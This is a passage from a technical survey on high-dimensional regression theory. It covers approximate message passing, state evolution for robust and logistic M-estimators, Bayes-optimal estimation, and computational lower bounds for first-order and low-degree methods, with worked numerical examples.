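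Nishiyama and Imaizumi also ran logistic regression with 2,048 rows, 1,024 coefficients and batches of 10. At several learning rates, the training and test classification errors of SGD, averaged over ten runs, agreed well with those predicted by the equations for the flow. This comparison tests the theorem and the approximation of SGD by the flow together. Both experiments generate labels with the sign function, whose jump violates the smoothness conditions of the theorems, so the agreement is evidence that the predictions hold somewhat beyond the conditions assumed in the proofs.

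| Result | Algorithm | Batch size | Step size | Length of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gerbelot and colleagues | SGD | fixed fraction q of the rows | γ fixed | fixed number of steps |
| Fan and Wang | SGD and stochastic gradient flow | one row up to order nᵃ, a < 1 | κ fixed | fixed number of passes |
| Nishiyama and Imaizumi | stochastic gradient flow | enters only through κ | κ fixed | limited time, unless the loss is squared |

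These theorems also cover networks with a fixed number of hidden units. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) studies one-pass SGD for a model in which each coefficient is a product of two trained weights.

The theorems for reused data assume that SGD draws every batch independently. Much practical software instead shuffles the rows and visits each one once per pass. Fan and Wang expect their method to extend to fixed visiting orders, but with different and usually more complicated equations. The behaviour of SGD over very many passes is also an open question for non-convex losses. Gerbelot and colleagues report that their numerical solver works well only for fairly short runs. Fan and Wang's solver is faster for SGD than for either flow, because SGD visits each row only a few times in a few passes.

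## Robust regression and logistic regression

With squared error, a few wildly wrong observations can dominate the fit, because the loss grows with the square of the residual. Squared error also suits yes-or-no outcomes badly. In both cases, statisticians minimise other losses, and an extension of AMP predicts the error of the resulting coefficients. These predictions differ from those of the textbook formulas, which assume that n is much larger than p.

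### Losses and the proximal operator

An M-estimator is the vector b that minimises a sum of losses, one for each observation:

minimise Σᵢ L(yᵢ, xᵢ·b).

Here xᵢ is row i of X, and L(y, f) is the loss when the fitted value is f and the observation is y. Robust regression keeps the linear model but often uses the Huber loss. For a residual u = y − f and a cutoff h, it is

L = u²/2 if |u| ≤ h, and h|u| − h²/2 otherwise.

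Its slope never exceeds h, which limits the influence of any single observation.

In logistic regression, y is 0 or 1, and the probability that y = 1 is S(x·β), where S(f) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) is the sigmoid function. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the vector that makes the observed outcomes most probable. It minimises the logistic loss

L(y, f) = log(1 + eᶠ) − yf.

AMP needs one more ingredient, the proximal operator of the loss with scale c > 0:

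prox(f; y, c) = the value of x that minimises c L(y, x) + ½(x − f)².

It moves a fitted value f towards the observation, and a larger c allows a larger move. The size of the move is d = prox(f; y, c) − f. Setting the derivative to zero gives d = −c L′(y, f + d), where L′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the fitted value. For squared error, d is the fraction c/(1 + c) of the residual. For the Huber loss it is the same fraction, capped at ch in either direction. The logistic loss has no closed formula for d, but a computer solves the equation in one unknown quickly. (Soft thresholding is the proximal operator of the absolute value.)

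### Generalised AMP

The original AMP iteration transforms only the coefficients. Generalised AMP, which Feng and colleagues trace to work by Rangan in 2011, also transforms the fitted values:

fₜ = Xbₜ − ωₜrₜ₋₁

rₜ = gₜ(fₜ, y)

sₜ = Xᵀrₜ − aₜbₜ

bₜ₊₁ = ηₜ(sₜ)

The Onsager coefficient ωₜ is the same as before. The new coefficient aₜ is the derivative of gₜ with respect to fₜ, averaged over the n rows, so there are now two correction terms. When gₜ(f, y) = y − f, aₜ equals −1 and the algorithm reduces to the original AMP.

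To minimise a loss without a penalty, take the identity as the denoiser and set rₜ = δdₜ, where dₜ is the proximal move for fₜ with scale cₜ. Choose cₜ so that the average derivative of dₜ with respect to fₜ is −1/δ. Then ωₜ = 1/δ and aₜ = −1, and the iteration becomes

fₜ = Xbₜ − dₜ₋₁

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ + δXᵀdₜ.

At a fixed point, Xᵀd = 0 and Xb = f + d. Since d = −c L′(y, f + d), it follows that Xᵀ L′(y, Xb) = 0, so the gradient of the training loss is zero. As with the Lasso, a fixed point of AMP solves the optimisation problem.

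Subtracting dₜ₋₁ removes the effect of each observation on its own fitted value, so fₜ behaves like a prediction for a new row. Let f∗ be a typical entry of Xβ, with variance ν² = E[B²]/δ. If a coefficient of bₜ behaves like μₜB plus Gaussian noise of variance vₜ, then fₜ behaves like μₜf∗ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance vₜ/δ. State evolution is a recursion for μₜ and vₜ:

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + (δ/ν²) E[f∗dₜ]

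vₜ₊₁ = δ² E[dₜ²], with cₜ chosen so that E[∂dₜ/∂fₜ] = −1/δ.

By Stein's lemma, δXᵀdₜ contains bₜ with coefficient δE[∂dₜ/∂fₜ]. The choice of cₜ makes this coefficient −1, so the old estimate and its noise cancel in bₜ₊₁, leaving a multiple of β plus fresh Gaussian noise with variance δ²E[dₜ²].

### The variance formula for robust regression

In the linear model, μₜ = 1 from the first step onwards, so only the mean squared error mₜ of bₜ needs tracking. The corrected residual y − fₜ behaves like ε + √(mₜ/δ) Z. Write Ψ(u; c) for the proximal move as a function of the corrected residual u. The recursion is then

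mₜ₊₁ = δ² E[Ψ(ε + √(mₜ/δ) Z; cₜ)²], where cₜ solves E[Ψ′(ε + √(mₜ/δ) Z; cₜ)] = 1/δ.

For squared error, Ψ is u/δ, and this is the earlier recursion for least squares.

Donoho and Montanari (2013), in *High Dimensional Robust M-Estimation*, used this recursion to find the variance of M-estimators. Noureddine El Karoui and colleagues had reached the same formula shortly before through simulations and a heuristic argument. Let m∗ be the fixed point, c∗ the matching scale and U = ε + √(m∗/δ) Z. Since E[Ψ′(U)] = 1/δ, the fixed-point equation can be written as

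m∗ = E[Ψ(U; c∗)²] / (E[Ψ′(U; c∗)])².

The classical formula, which Peter Huber derived for fixed p and growing n, has the same form, with ε in place of U and the derivative of the loss in place of Ψ. It therefore omits the noise that errors in the other coefficients add to each observation, as well as each observation's pull on its own fitted value.

How much larger must the variance be? In classical theory, no M-estimator has a variance below 1/I(ε), where I is the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely a distribution's position can be determined from samples. Applying the same bound to U gives m∗ ≥ 1/I(U). Adding independent Gaussian noise of variance m∗/δ raises the inverse of the Fisher information by at least m∗/δ, so

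m∗ ≥ 1/I(ε) + m∗/δ, and therefore m∗ ≥ [n/(n − p)] / I(ε).

With twice as many observations as coefficients, the variance is at least double the classical limit, whatever the loss. Classical theory attains that limit by using the negative log of the noise density as the loss, but Donoho and Montanari point out that this choice is no longer efficient in the proportional regime. This loss is matched to the distribution of ε, whereas the effective noise in the estimation problem is U.

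### A worked example with outliers

Donoho and Montanari's example has n = 1,000 observations and p = 200 coefficients, so δ = 5. The average squared coefficient is 36. The noise is standard normal for 95% of the observations and equals 10 for the rest, and the Huber cutoff is 3. Starting from b₀ = 0, the recursion gives these values:

| Step t | Mean squared error mₜ | Scale cₜ |
| --- | --- | --- |
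| 0 | 36.0 | 0.335 |
| 1 | 10.3 | 0.277 |
| 2 | 4.10 | 0.268 |
| 3 | 2.73 | 0.267 |
| 4 | 2.43 | 0.267 |
| limit | 2.35 | 0.267 |

The classical formula gives 1.55 for this loss and noise, so the true variance is about 50% higher. Least squares would have a much larger error, 5.95 × 5/4 = 7.44.

Donoho and Montanari ran AMP for 20 iterations on one data set and computed the Huber estimate separately with a general-purpose solver. AMP converged to the solver's estimate, with a root mean squared error of 1.62. The limit of the state evolution recursion was 1.53, and this gap is unsurprising with only 200 coefficients. When they averaged results over ten data sets, the squared error, the absolute error and the scale all stayed very close to the predictions at every iteration, though the experiment was small. *A non-asymptotic distributional theory of approximate message passing* (2024) studies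 the finite-sample behavior of AMP in sparse and robust regression.

Huber regression is also equivalent to a Lasso problem. Adding an outlier term oᵢ for each observation gives the objective ½‖y − Xb − o‖² + h Σᵢ|oᵢ|, which is minimised over both b and o. Minimising over o alone leaves the Huber loss of y − Xb, so robust regression finds a sparse vector of outliers and fits least squares to the corrected data. Eliminating b instead gives a Lasso problem with n unknowns and n − p observations.

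### Why logistic coefficients come out too large

Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, showed that maximum-likelihood coefficients in logistic regression are too large even when n is five or ten times p. Textbooks describe these coefficients as approximately unbiased, and a common rule of thumb is to rely on this once n is at least that large. The paper uses the recursion above for μₜ and vₜ, with the logistic loss. At its fixed point (μ, v, c), a typical estimated coefficient behaves like μB plus Gaussian noise of variance v, and μ is greater than 1.

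The reason lies in the condition for the fixed point. For the logistic loss, d = c(y − S(f + d)), so E[f∗d] = 0 means that

E[f∗ S(f + d)] = E[f∗ S(f∗)].

The fitted values on the training data, f + d, must therefore give probabilities that vary with f∗ as strongly as the true ones do. But f + d equals μf∗ plus a fluctuation W, which comes from the errors in all the coefficients, is uncorrelated with f∗, and has variance (v/δ)(1 − 1/δ). Because the sigmoid flattens at both ends, averaging over W weakens the response to f∗, and μ has to exceed 1 to compensate. Linear regression has no sigmoid, so the fluctuation averages out and μ stays at 1.

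Treating W as Gaussian and independent of f∗ gives the rough estimate μ ≈ √(1 + (π/8) Var W). In the examples below, the estimate is 1.55 for five observations per coefficient (the exact value is 1.499) and 1.18 for ten (the exact value is 1.168).

### Predicted and measured bias

Sur and Candès fixed the variance of the log-odds at ν² = 5, so that about 95% of the true probabilities lay between 0.011 and 0.989. With 4,000 observations and 800 coefficients, the recursion gives μ = 1.499 and a noise standard deviation of 4.744. In their plot of estimated against true coefficients, the points scattered around a line of slope 1.499. Over 10,000 simulated data sets, the estimates of coefficients whose true value was zero had a standard deviation of about 4.75, whereas the classical formula gives 2.66.

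If we ignore the noise, a patient whose true risk is 90% would get an estimated risk of about 96%, because the estimated log-odds are 1.5 times the true value. Significance tests also produce too many false positives. Among coefficients that were truly zero, 10.8% had a p-value below 5%, and 0.136% had one below 0.01%, almost fourteen times the expected share.

With ten observations per coefficient, the coefficients are still 17% too large. Sur and Candès checked the predictions in this case with 68,000 runs at each of three sizes:

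| | Predicted | p = 200 | p = 400 | p = 800 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflation factor μ | 1.1678 | 1.1703 | 1.1687 | 1.1681 |
| Noise standard deviation √v | 3.3466 | 3.3567 | 3.3519 | 3.3489 |

The theory also corrects the likelihood-ratio test, which compares the fit with and without a given feature. The test statistic follows a chi-square distribution multiplied by v/(δc), which is 1.166 here. With this factor and p = 800, 5.01% of the p-values for zero coefficients fell below 5%.

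### When a line separates the two classes

Sometimes a vector b gives a positive fitted value to every observation with y = 1 and a negative one to every observation with y = 0. Doubling b then lowers the logistic loss, and so does doubling it again, so no finite maximum-likelihood estimate exists. Candès and Sur found the boundary in a companion paper. In the limit, the estimate exists if

1/δ < min over t of E[(max(Z − tV, 0))²],

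and does not exist if the inequality is reversed. Here V has density 2S(νx)φ(x), where φ is the standard normal density. Without any signal (ν = 0), the right side is ½, so the estimate needs more than two observations per coefficient. At ν² = 5 it is about 0.326, and the requirement rises to about 3.1, since a strong signal makes the classes easier to separate.

Sur and Candès report that the fixed-point equations have a unique solution when the estimate exists and no solution otherwise. As p/n rises towards the boundary, μ grows without limit. For the case without signal, *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression* (2017) plots the map from vₜ to vₜ₊₁ at p/n = 0.3, where it has a fixed point. When vₜ is very large, each step multiplies it by a factor that depends only on δ. At δ = 2.5 the factor is about 0.85, so large values shrink and the recursion settles.

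At δ = 1.6, each iteration multiplies the noise variance by about 1.3, so the noise grows forever. The average derivative of the proximal move has to be −1/δ, which has absolute value above ½ when δ < 2. Without signal, half of the rows are misclassified, so moving only those cannot satisfy the condition. The scale c has to become so large that the proximal operator also pushes correctly classified rows further from the decision boundary. With k defined by Φ(k) = 1/δ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + k² + δkφ(k), which exceeds 1 whenever δ < 2.

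The boundary can also be used to estimate ν, which is unknown in practice and is the only feature of β that affects the predictions. Sur and Candès draw smaller and smaller random subsets of the rows until half of the subsets are separable, then read ν off the boundary at that size. In the example with μ = 1.499, this method estimated μ as 1.511, and dividing the coefficients by that estimate removed nearly all of the bias.

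### From AMP's iterates to the trained estimator

Donoho and Montanari prove that their recursion describes AMP after any fixed number of steps for convex losses whose slope has a bounded derivative, including the Huber loss. This result alone does not describe the estimate that a software package returns. For separable data, for example, the recursion gives a finite vₜ at every step even though no finite estimate exists.

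To draw conclusions about the estimator, one must show that AMP converges to the minimiser. Donoho and Montanari start AMP from a vector whose mean squared error is already m∗, which they can do because a proof may use β. The error then stays at m∗ while the iterates converge to a single vector, which they show is the M-estimator. Their theorem requires δ > 1 and a loss with curvature bounded below by a positive number. This excludes the Huber loss, which is linear beyond its cutoff, though they expect the result to hold there too. Sur and Candès use the same approach for logistic loss.

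Convexity helps in several ways. The proximal operator always has a single value, and any point with zero gradient is a global minimum. Curvature bounded below also makes a vector with a nearly zero gradient close to the minimiser when δ > 1. Finally, convexity makes the iteration stable. Two runs of AMP that differ slightly have a squared distance that each step multiplies by

δ E[(∂d/∂f)²].

For a convex loss, the derivative lies between −1 and 0 and averages −1/δ, so its mean square is less than 1/δ and the factor is below 1. The same approach covers other convex problems. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) uses it to predict the errors of linear classifiers trained to withstand deliberately altered inputs.

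### Non-convex losses

The Tukey loss is constant beyond its cutoff, so a distant outlier has no influence on the fit, but this also makes the loss non-convex. Physicists had long expected the fixed-point equations to hold for many non-convex losses, provided that the stability factor above stays below 1. Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues proved this for the global minimum in *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions* (2025). They used the Gaussian min-max theorem to obtain a lower bound on the training loss, then showed that generalised AMP, started from a mixture of β and noise chosen to match the fixed point, reaches that bound if the stability condition holds. They also assumed that the proximal operator varies smoothly enough, and that the loss or a constraint keeps the minimiser finite.

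Vilucchio and colleagues applied the result to regression with outliers, adding a ridge penalty and a small extra term that makes the Tukey loss grow at large residuals. When both losses were optimally tuned, the Tukey loss gave a lower error than the Huber loss in their setting. Simulations agreed with the predictions.

However, gradient descent could stop at a local minimum with a different error. This is hard to rule out with AMP, because a proof would need a version of AMP that converges to every minimum of interest. In *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension*, Asgari, Montanari and Saeed (2025) instead bound the expected number of local minima with given properties. They use the Kac–Rice formula, which gives the expected number of points where a random function has zero gradient. Montanari and Saeed (2026) apply the bound to non-convex losses in *Topological trivialization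 in non-convex empirical risk minimization*. They show that, under regularity conditions and for large enough δ, all local minima within a fixed distance of β have the same error in the limit, and the fixed-point equations give this error.

Their example uses the Tukey loss with cutoff 1 and signal strength ν = 1. The noise is ±0.35 for 98% of the observations and ten times larger for the rest. As δ falls to a threshold of about 5, the stability factor rises to 1 and the smallest curvature of the training loss at the minimum falls to zero. They ran gradient descent from 30 random starting points on the same data. All runs ended at the same estimate when δ was above the threshold, but at different estimates when it was below. With 500 coefficients, the measured estimation and training errors matched the predictions of the fixed-point equations above the threshold.

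The exact threshold is a conjecture based on these experiments and a heuristic argument, and the proof covers only larger values of δ. The proof also does not rule out poor local minima far from β, where the Tukey loss is flat. Montanari and Saeed's calculations suggest that any such minima have a much higher training loss, so an analyst could recognise them by comparing the training loss of several runs.

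## Bayesian regression with the correct prior

The Lasso assumes only that β is sparse. An analyst who knows the full distribution of the coefficients can do better with the posterior mean, but nobody knows how to compute it efficiently for most priors. Bayes AMP, which uses the conditional mean as its denoiser, is a fast substitute. State evolution predicts its error, and a function built from the same recursion gives the error of the exact posterior mean. The two errors often agree, but in some problems Bayes AMP does much worse.

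### The denoiser for a sparse Gaussian prior

Suppose that each coefficient is zero with probability 1 − ε and otherwise a draw from the standard normal distribution. AMP's estimate before denoising behaves like x = B + τZ. This is normal with variance τ² if the coefficient is zero, and normal with variance 1 + τ² if it is not. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the coefficient is non-zero:

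w(x) = 1 / [1 + ((1 − ε)/ε) √((1 + τ²)/τ²) exp(−x²/(2τ²(1 + τ²)))].

If the coefficient is non-zero, its conditional mean is x/(1 + τ²), the linear shrinkage of the first worked example. If it is zero, its mean is zero. The denoiser is therefore

η(x) = w(x) x/(1 + τ²).

With ε = 0.4 and τ² = 0.1, an observation of 0.5 has a 39% chance of coming from a non-zero coefficient, and the denoiser returns 0.175. An observation of 1.5 almost certainly comes from a non-zero coefficient, and the denoiser returns 1.36. Soft thresholding would subtract the same amount from both.

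Let mmse(τ²) be the expected squared error of this denoiser, the smallest error that anyone can achieve when estimating one coefficient from one copy with noise of variance τ². State evolution becomes

τ²ₜ₊₁ = σ² + (1/δ) mmse(τₜ²).

For a conditional mean, E[Bη] = E[η²], so the error is ε − E[η²]. This reduces to an integral over one normal variable:

mmse(τ²) = ε − (ε/(1 + τ²)) E[Z² w(√(1 + τ²) Z)].

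### Where the recursion stops

Without noise in the observations, each step multiplies the effective noise by mmse(τ²)/(δτ²). The noise shrinks as long as the ratio mmse(τ²)/τ² is below δ. For ε = 0.4, numerical integration gives these values:

| Effective noise τ² | mmse(τ²) | mmse(τ²)/τ² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| 0.50 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| 0.30 | 0.145 | 0.482 |
| 0.20 | 0.106 | 0.531 |
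| 0.10 | 0.058 | 0.578 |
| 0.05 | 0.029 | 0.589 |
| 0.03 | 0.017 | 0.582 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.549 |

The ratio peaks at about 0.589 and then falls towards ε = 0.4 as τ² goes to zero, because when the noise is tiny the denoiser estimates nearly all the zero coefficients as almost exactly zero, and each non-zero coefficient has a mean squared error of about τ².

With δ = 0.65, the ratio is always below δ and AMP recovers β exactly. Its slowest steps, near τ² = 0.05, each reduce the noise by about 9%. With δ = 0.6, the slowest steps each reduce it by less than 2%, so AMP needs many more of them.

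With δ = 0.5, the recursion starts at τ₀² = 0.8 and stops at τ² ≈ 0.26, where the ratio of mean squared error to τ² reaches 0.5. The mean squared error there is 0.131, about a third of the error from estimating every coefficient as zero. The ratio drops below 0.5 again when τ² is under about 0.002, so AMP would converge to the exact answer if it started from an estimate with a mean squared error below about 0.001.

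For soft thresholding, the bottleneck is at zero error, where the ratio for ε = 0.4 is about 0.75, so the error of soft-thresholding AMP rises gradually from zero as δ falls below 0.75. For Bayes AMP, the bottleneck is at a positive noise level, so the final error jumps as δ falls below 0.589.

### The potential function

When the recursion has several fixed points, state evolution shows which one AMP reaches, but the exact posterior mean may correspond to another. A potential function identifies it. In the scaling used here it is

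V(τ²) = I(B; B + τZ) + (δ/2)[log(τ²/σ²) + σ²/τ² − 1],

where I is the mutual information, which measures how much the noisy copy reveals about the coefficient. The derivative of I with respect to 1/τ² is half of mmse(τ²), so

V′(τ²) = (δ/(2τ⁴)) [τ² − σ² − mmse(τ²)/δ].

The bracket is the current effective noise minus the next one, so the derivative is zero exactly at the fixed points of state evolution, and every AMP step decreases V. Since mmse(τ²) increases with τ², a step cannot jump over a fixed point. AMP starts on the high-noise side and converges to the first fixed point it reaches, which is the one with the largest error.

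The global minimum of V gives the true Bayes error. Physicists derived this formula with the replica method, and *The Replica-Symmetric Prediction for Compressed Sensing with Gaussian Matrices is Exact* (Reeves and Pfister, 2016) proves it for Gaussian X. The proof assumes that the coefficients have a bounded fourth moment and that the predicted error, as a function of δ, crosses the curve of fixed points at most once. One can check the second condition numerically for a given prior. The result holds for all δ except where the predicted error jumps.

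Reeves and Pfister's proof adds one observation at a time. Given the data so far, a new observation is nearly Gaussian with variance τ², of which σ² is noise, so it adds ½ log(τ²/σ²) to the information about β. They also show that the Bayes error must satisfy the fixed-point equation at almost every δ. These two facts don't determine where the error jumps from one fixed point to another. However, the total information is known when δ is very large, and the information added over all values of δ sums to this total for only one jump point.

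### Impossible, missed and achieved

We can also use the potential V to find how many observations are enough when σ² is close to zero. At a solution with τ² close to σ², the mutual information is about (ε/2) log(1/σ²) and the second term of V is of order 1. At a solution with a large error, the mutual information is of order 1 and the second term is about (δ/2) log(1/σ²). So for small enough σ², the accurate solution is the global minimum of V whenever δ > ε.

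A more direct argument gives the same limit. With slightly more observations than non-zero coefficients, one can try every possible set of non-zero positions, though the number of sets grows exponentially with p. Only the correct set gives a consistent system of equations.

Krzakala, Mézard and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilistic Reconstruction in Compressed Sensing*, worked out the resulting regions for this prior. With ε = 0.4 and no noise they are:

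| Observations per coefficient | Best possible estimator | Bayes AMP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| δ below 0.40 | cannot recover β | cannot recover β |
| δ from 0.40 to about 0.59 | recovers β exactly | stops at a positive error |
| δ above about 0.59 | recovers β exactly | recovers β exactly |

For 1,000 coefficients, of which 400 are non-zero, exhaustive search needs just over 400 observations, Bayes AMP about 590 and the Lasso about 750. Krzakala and colleagues also compared the recursion with AMP runs on 15,000 coefficients. For both Gaussian and random-sign matrices, the measured errors closely followed the predicted curves, whether AMP succeeded or stopped early.

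The middle region depends on the prior. It disappears, and AMP succeeds down to δ = ε, if the non-zero coefficients cluster around +1 and −1 with variance 0.1 and at least about 80% of the coefficients are non-zero.

Even a little noise shrinks the middle region considerably, because the advantage of the accurate solution grows only with the logarithm of 1/σ². With ε = 0.4 and δ = 0.5, the accurate solution is the global minimum of V only if σ² is below roughly one millionth. For somewhat larger σ², AMP's error of 0.131 is the lowest that any estimator can achieve. According to Krzakala and colleagues, the jump disappears for every ε once δσ² exceeds about 0.00078, and AMP is then optimal at every δ. With some discrete priors, a gap remains at much higher noise levels.

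### No first-order method does better

AMP's failure in the middle region could be a weakness of AMP or a limit on all similar algorithms. In their 2020 paper on general first-order methods, Celentano and colleagues proved that it is a limit on all of them. After t steps, which use 2t − 1 multiplications by X or its transpose, no such method has a mean squared error below

mmse(τ²ₜ₋₁),

in the limit of large n and p. Here the τ's come from the recursion for Bayes AMP, and mmse(τ²ₜ₋₁) is the error of its estimate bₜ. The bound holds for non-convex losses too, and it extends to generalised linear models, with a longer recursion.

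In the first worked example, the error of Bayes AMP was 0.009 to 0.015 below that of gradient descent with step size 0.5 at each of the first three steps. First-order methods could therefore improve on gradient descent only slightly there.

The original proof starts from the reduction to AMP, shows that the resulting algorithm has the same error as message passing on a tree, and then uses the fact that belief propagation is optimal on trees. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Statistically Optimal First Order Algorithms*, prove the result without using a tree. They combine the AMP iterates into vectors whose noise parts are orthogonal, compute the error with state evolution, and minimise it over all choices of denoiser.

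For the linear model, the argument is a short induction. By the same reduction, the output of any first-order method after t + 1 steps is a row-wise function of AMP estimates s₀, …, sₜ, where each sₖ behaves like B + Gₖ with correlated Gaussian noise. Let Tₜ be the smallest noise variance among weighted averages of s₀, …, sₜ whose weights sum to 1. The differences between the sₖ and the average with this variance contain no signal, and their noise is independent of the noise in that average, so they don't help estimate B. The error of the method is therefore at least mmse(Tₜ).

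It remains to show that Tₜ is at least τₜ². By the covariance rule from the first section, a weighted average with weights wₖ has noise variance

σ² + (1/δ) E[(Σₖ wₖDₖ)²].

Since the weights add up to 1, the sum Σₖ wₖDₖ is the error of the averaged estimate Σₖ wₖbₖ. This estimate depends only on s₀, …, sₜ₋₁, so its mean squared error is at least mmse(Tₜ₋₁). Therefore

Tₜ ≥ σ² + (1/δ) mmse(Tₜ₋₁).

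At t = 0 the two variances are equal because both methods start from b₀ = 0. If Tₜ₋₁ ≥ τ²ₜ₋₁, then Tₜ ≥ τ²ₜ, because mmse increases with the noise. Bayes AMP attains equality at every step.

Montanari and Wu also allow matrices with independent non-Gaussian entries. They used the bound to benchmark algorithms for phase retrieval, where the observations are the squares of the entries of Xβ. With 400 coefficients and 600 or 1,000 observations, Bayes AMP reached the bound at each of the first ten iterations. Gradient descent and two other first-order methods fell well short of it, even with tuned step sizes. One algorithm outside the class, which solves a full optimisation problem at each step, came close to the bound with 1,000 observations, but ten iterations took 59 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds for Bayes AMP.

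### Convex penalties

The lower bound covers a fixed number of steps, so it does not directly cover the exact minimiser of a training loss, which may take many more steps to find. In *Fundamental Barriers to High-Dimensional Regression with Convex Penalties*, Celentano and Montanari (2019) studied estimators that minimise squared error plus a convex penalty, which may depend on the prior but must treat all coefficients alike. They proved, under a technical condition on the penalty, that no such estimator beats Bayes AMP.

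Bayes AMP can do much better than convex methods. One simulation had 740 noiseless observations and 2,000 coefficients, each equal to 0, 0.2 or 1 (in rescaled units), with about 30% non-zero. Bayes AMP recovered all the coefficients in 495 of 500 runs. The tightest convex relaxation, which searches the convex hull of the possible coefficient vectors, never recovered them all, and its median error was 17% of the variance of the coefficients. This is consistent with the theoretical lower bound of 18% for any convex penalty, given the finite size of the simulation.

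A second simulation added noise and set each coefficient to +1 or −1 with probability 0.1 each, and to 0 otherwise. At δ = 0.45, the best convex penalty matched Bayes AMP, and both had substantially higher error than the predicted Bayes error. At δ = 0.5 and 0.6, the convex method had higher error than Bayes AMP, whose error was above the Bayes error. At δ = 0.75, Bayes AMP was optimal at every noise level, and the convex method was worse.

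### The conjecture and the evidence from polynomials

Celentano and Montanari state the conjecture, which had circulated informally for years, that Bayes AMP has the smallest mean squared error of all polynomial-time algorithms in the proportional regime for the linear model with Gaussian X, Gaussian noise and a known prior. The barrier in the potential is the physical reason to believe it. Gamarnik, Moore and Zdeborová (2022), in *Disordered Systems Insights on Computational Hardness*, describe how algorithms that follow physical dynamics get stuck in the states behind such barriers or take exponential time to leave them. They think that, with a few isolated exceptions, no algorithm avoids this.

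A proof is well beyond current methods because standard complexity theory concerns worst-case inputs, and the data here are random. Researchers instead prove limits for large classes of algorithms, such as low-degree polynomials, which estimate each unknown by a polynomial of degree at most D in the data. A common heuristic equates polynomial time with degree of order log n, and degree D with a running time of about n to the power D.

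Low-degree polynomials can closely approximate AMP, because every AMP step multiplies by the data matrix and applies a function that a polynomial can approximate. They also cover some convex methods indirectly. For example, *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) points out that a limit on low-degree polynomials is heuristic evidence of the same limit on the Lasso, since AMP approximates it.

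The sharpest results concern a different model, the spiked Wigner model. The data there are a symmetric matrix

Y = θθᵀ/√n + W,

where θ is an unknown vector with independent entries from a known prior and W is Gaussian noise. Bayes AMP for this model also has a one-number recursion and a potential whose global minimum gives the Bayes error, and for some sparse priors AMP stops short of that minimum.

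Montanari and Alex Wein proved that no polynomial of constant degree beats Bayes AMP in this model if the prior has a non-zero mean. In May 2026 the survey *High-Dimensional Statistics* still listed the question as open, because the low-degree heuristic requires a proof for logarithmic degree, not just constant degree. Li's *Almost Sharp Equivalence between Approximate Message Passing and Low-Degree Polynomials* (2026) then extended the result to any degree that grows more slowly than n^(1/60), for priors with a non-zero mean and light tails.

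Li's proof bounds the correlation between a polynomial and an entry of θ, divided by the polynomial's size. The size is hard to compute because Y mixes signal and noise. Earlier proofs averaged over the signal first, which works when polynomials are almost uncorrelated with the signal but makes the bound too loose otherwise. This makes matching AMP's exact error harder than showing that nothing can be learned. Li therefore keeps part of the signal in the calculation, as an extra noisy copy of θ whose noise level matches AMP's fixed point. A copy with no information would reproduce the old bound, and an exact copy would give a lower bound of zero on the error.

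In *Degree-o(n) optimality of Approximate Message Passing*, Fu, Jones and colleagues (November 2026) extended the result to every degree that grows more slowly than n and to priors with mean zero. They assume that the potential curves upwards at AMP's fixed point, which holds at almost every signal strength. Without this assumption, their bound covers degrees that grow more slowly than n^(1/5). They also construct polynomials of degree order log n that match AMP's error. For bounded priors, at almost every signal strength, polynomials of degree proportional to n can approach the Bayes error, so their bound's range of degrees is essentially the largest possible. If the heuristic is right, beating AMP in this model takes nearly exponential time.

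This is strong evidence for the spiked Wigner model, but it supports the regression conjecture only by analogy. Fu and colleagues believe their method may extend to other models where AMP is conjectured to be optimal. They also note that the heuristic fails for some problems and that AMP is not always the best low-degree method. In tensor PCA, where the data are a noisy array with three or more indices built from one hidden vector, low-degree polynomials do better than AMP.

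### Lattice methods for discrete coefficients without noise

The conjecture, taken literally, is false when σ² = 0 and the coefficients are whole numbers. In that case, lattice basis reduction, a method from number theory, can recover β from a single observation. *High Dimensional Linear Regression using Lattice Basis Reduction* (2018) and *Inference in High-Dimensional Linear Regression via Lattice Basis Reduction* (2019) showed this, following earlier algorithms for the subset-sum problem.

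One observation gives the equation y = Σⱼ Xⱼβⱼ, where the Xⱼ are real numbers with infinitely many digits. Very few vectors of small integers satisfy it to many digits. The method turns the equation into a lattice, a regular grid of points in high-dimensional space, in which β corresponds to an unusually short vector. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász algorithm searches for short vectors in polynomial time. In dimension m, it can return a vector up to 2^(m/2) times as long as the shortest one, so the equation has to rule out all wrong vectors up to that length.

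There are about 2^(p²/2) whole-number vectors within that length, so the n observations must together supply about p²/2 binary digits to identify one of them, or about p/(2δ) digits each. For 1,000 coefficients and δ = 0.5, each observation must be precise to about 1,000 binary digits, or about 300 decimal digits, and noise of any fixed size destroys nearly all of them.

AMP and low-degree polynomials do not use such distant digits. Lattice methods have also overturned a prediction based on AMP. According to *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021), researchers had conjectured that noiseless phase retrieval was hard in a range where AMP fails, but lattice reduction solved it there.

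*Optimal Spectral Recovery of a Planted Vector in a Subspace* (2021) explains that supporters of the low-degree heuristic had limited it to problems with at least a constant amount of noise before these results appeared. The regression conjecture needs the same restriction, σ² > 0. Lattice methods also require discrete or nearly discrete values, so they do not help with the sparse Gaussian prior, even without noise.

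### Spatially coupled matrices

An experimenter who can choose X has another way to close the gap. *Statistical-physics-based reconstruction in compressed sensing* (Krzakala, Mézard and colleagues, 2011) compares AMP's bad fixed point to a liquid that stays liquid below its freezing point until a large enough crystal forms in one place and spreads. When the entries of X are independent with equal variance, every coefficient interferes equally with every other, so no group of coefficients can be recovered first and serve as the crystal.

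They therefore divided the coefficients and the observations into L groups. Each group of observations mainly measures its own group of coefficients and the neighbouring ones, so the large entries of X lie in a band along the diagonal. The first group, the seed, gets more observations per coefficient than AMP's threshold. The others get only slightly more than ε. The overall ratio is

δ = [δ_seed + (L − 1)δ_rest]/L,

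and the cost of the seed becomes negligible as L grows.

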